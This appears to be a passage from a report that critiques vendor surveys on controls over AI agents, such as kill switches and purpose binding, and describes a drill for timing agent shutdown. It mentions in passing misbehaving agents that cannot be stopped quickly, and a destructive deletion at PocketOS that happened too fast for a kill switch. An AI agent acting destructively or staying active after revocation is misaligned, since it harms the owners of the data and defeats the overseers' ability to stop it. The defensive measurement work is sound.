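Kiteworks' *CISA Drew the Red Lines on Agentic AI* claims that the six-agency guidance turned missing controls into a "compliance gap". Kiteworks, which sells software for controlling access to data, expects auditors, regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers to cite the guidance. They may well, since official advice can influence what counts as reasonable care. But Kiteworks gives no example of a penalty or judgment based on the guidance, and an organisation can depart from it for good reasons.

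### Surveys of practice

The most widely quoted figures on practice also come from Kiteworks. Its *2026 Data Security Forecast Findings* reports that 63% of organisations "cannot enforce purpose limitations" on their agents, 60% cannot stop a misbehaving agent quickly, and 55% cannot keep AI systems separate from the rest of the network. The company surveyed 225 security, IT and risk leaders in ten industries and eight regions. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, but a survey of this kind is unlikely to have used one.

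The word "cannot" overstates the answers. Kiteworks' *Data Security and Compliance Risk* reports that 37% of organisations have "purpose binding", which limits an agent to the purpose for which it has access, and 40% have a "kill switch". The 63% and 60% figures come from subtracting those shares from 100%. An organisation without a product called a kill switch may still be able to stop an agent within minutes by disabling its account, and one that reports having a kill switch may never have tested it.

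A second survey, with 459 respondents, followed in the second quarter of 2026. In Kiteworks' *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026), only 26% of organisations had applied purpose binding to agents and 30% had formally deployed a kill switch. Kiteworks concludes that its earlier forecast was too optimistic. Practice may have worsened, but the comparison is weak. The word "formally" could lower the count, and only 64% of the organisations had AI in production at all. If every organisation with a kill switch was among that 64%, then

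$$\frac{30}{64} \approx 47\%$$

of the organisations with AI in production had one, more than the 40% in the first survey. Many of the others may not have needed one yet.

Kiteworks also combines such answers into maturity scores, one of which uses 19 yes-or-no capabilities (Kiteworks, 2026). A "yes" can mean that a control covers one experimental agent or every agent in the company. Respondents also may not know about all their agents. SecurityInfoWatch reports that Kiteworks made a similar point when it said that the 35% of organisations that had not discovered a kind of AI activity it asked about may have lacked the means to detect it.

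The surveys cannot show whether the six-agency guidance changed anything. The first came before the guidance, and Kiteworks was collecting answers to the second around the time it appeared. Measuring its effect would require asking the same organisations the same questions before and after, and preferably inspecting their systems.

Independent figures are scarce. A vendor sponsored even the Cloud Security Alliance's survey. NIST, which has no product to sell, described giving agents a person's credentials as a common pattern in its August post, but it provided no percentage. Anthropic's figures on how many Claude Code users turn off permission prompts are based on observed behaviour rather than self-reports, but they cover one company's product and include users outside enterprises. Many organisations probably lack strong limits on their agents, but the evidence does not support a precise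 share.

A company can get a better measure of how quickly it can stop an agent by running a drill. Staff start a harmless agent in a test environment, order it cut off, and time how long its requests continue to succeed. Requests may succeed for longer than staff expect, because some services accept a token until it expires, even after an administrator has disabled the account behind it. Staff should also measure how long it takes someone to notice that an agent needs stopping. The deletion at PocketOS happened so quickly that even a working kill switch would almost certainly have been used too late.
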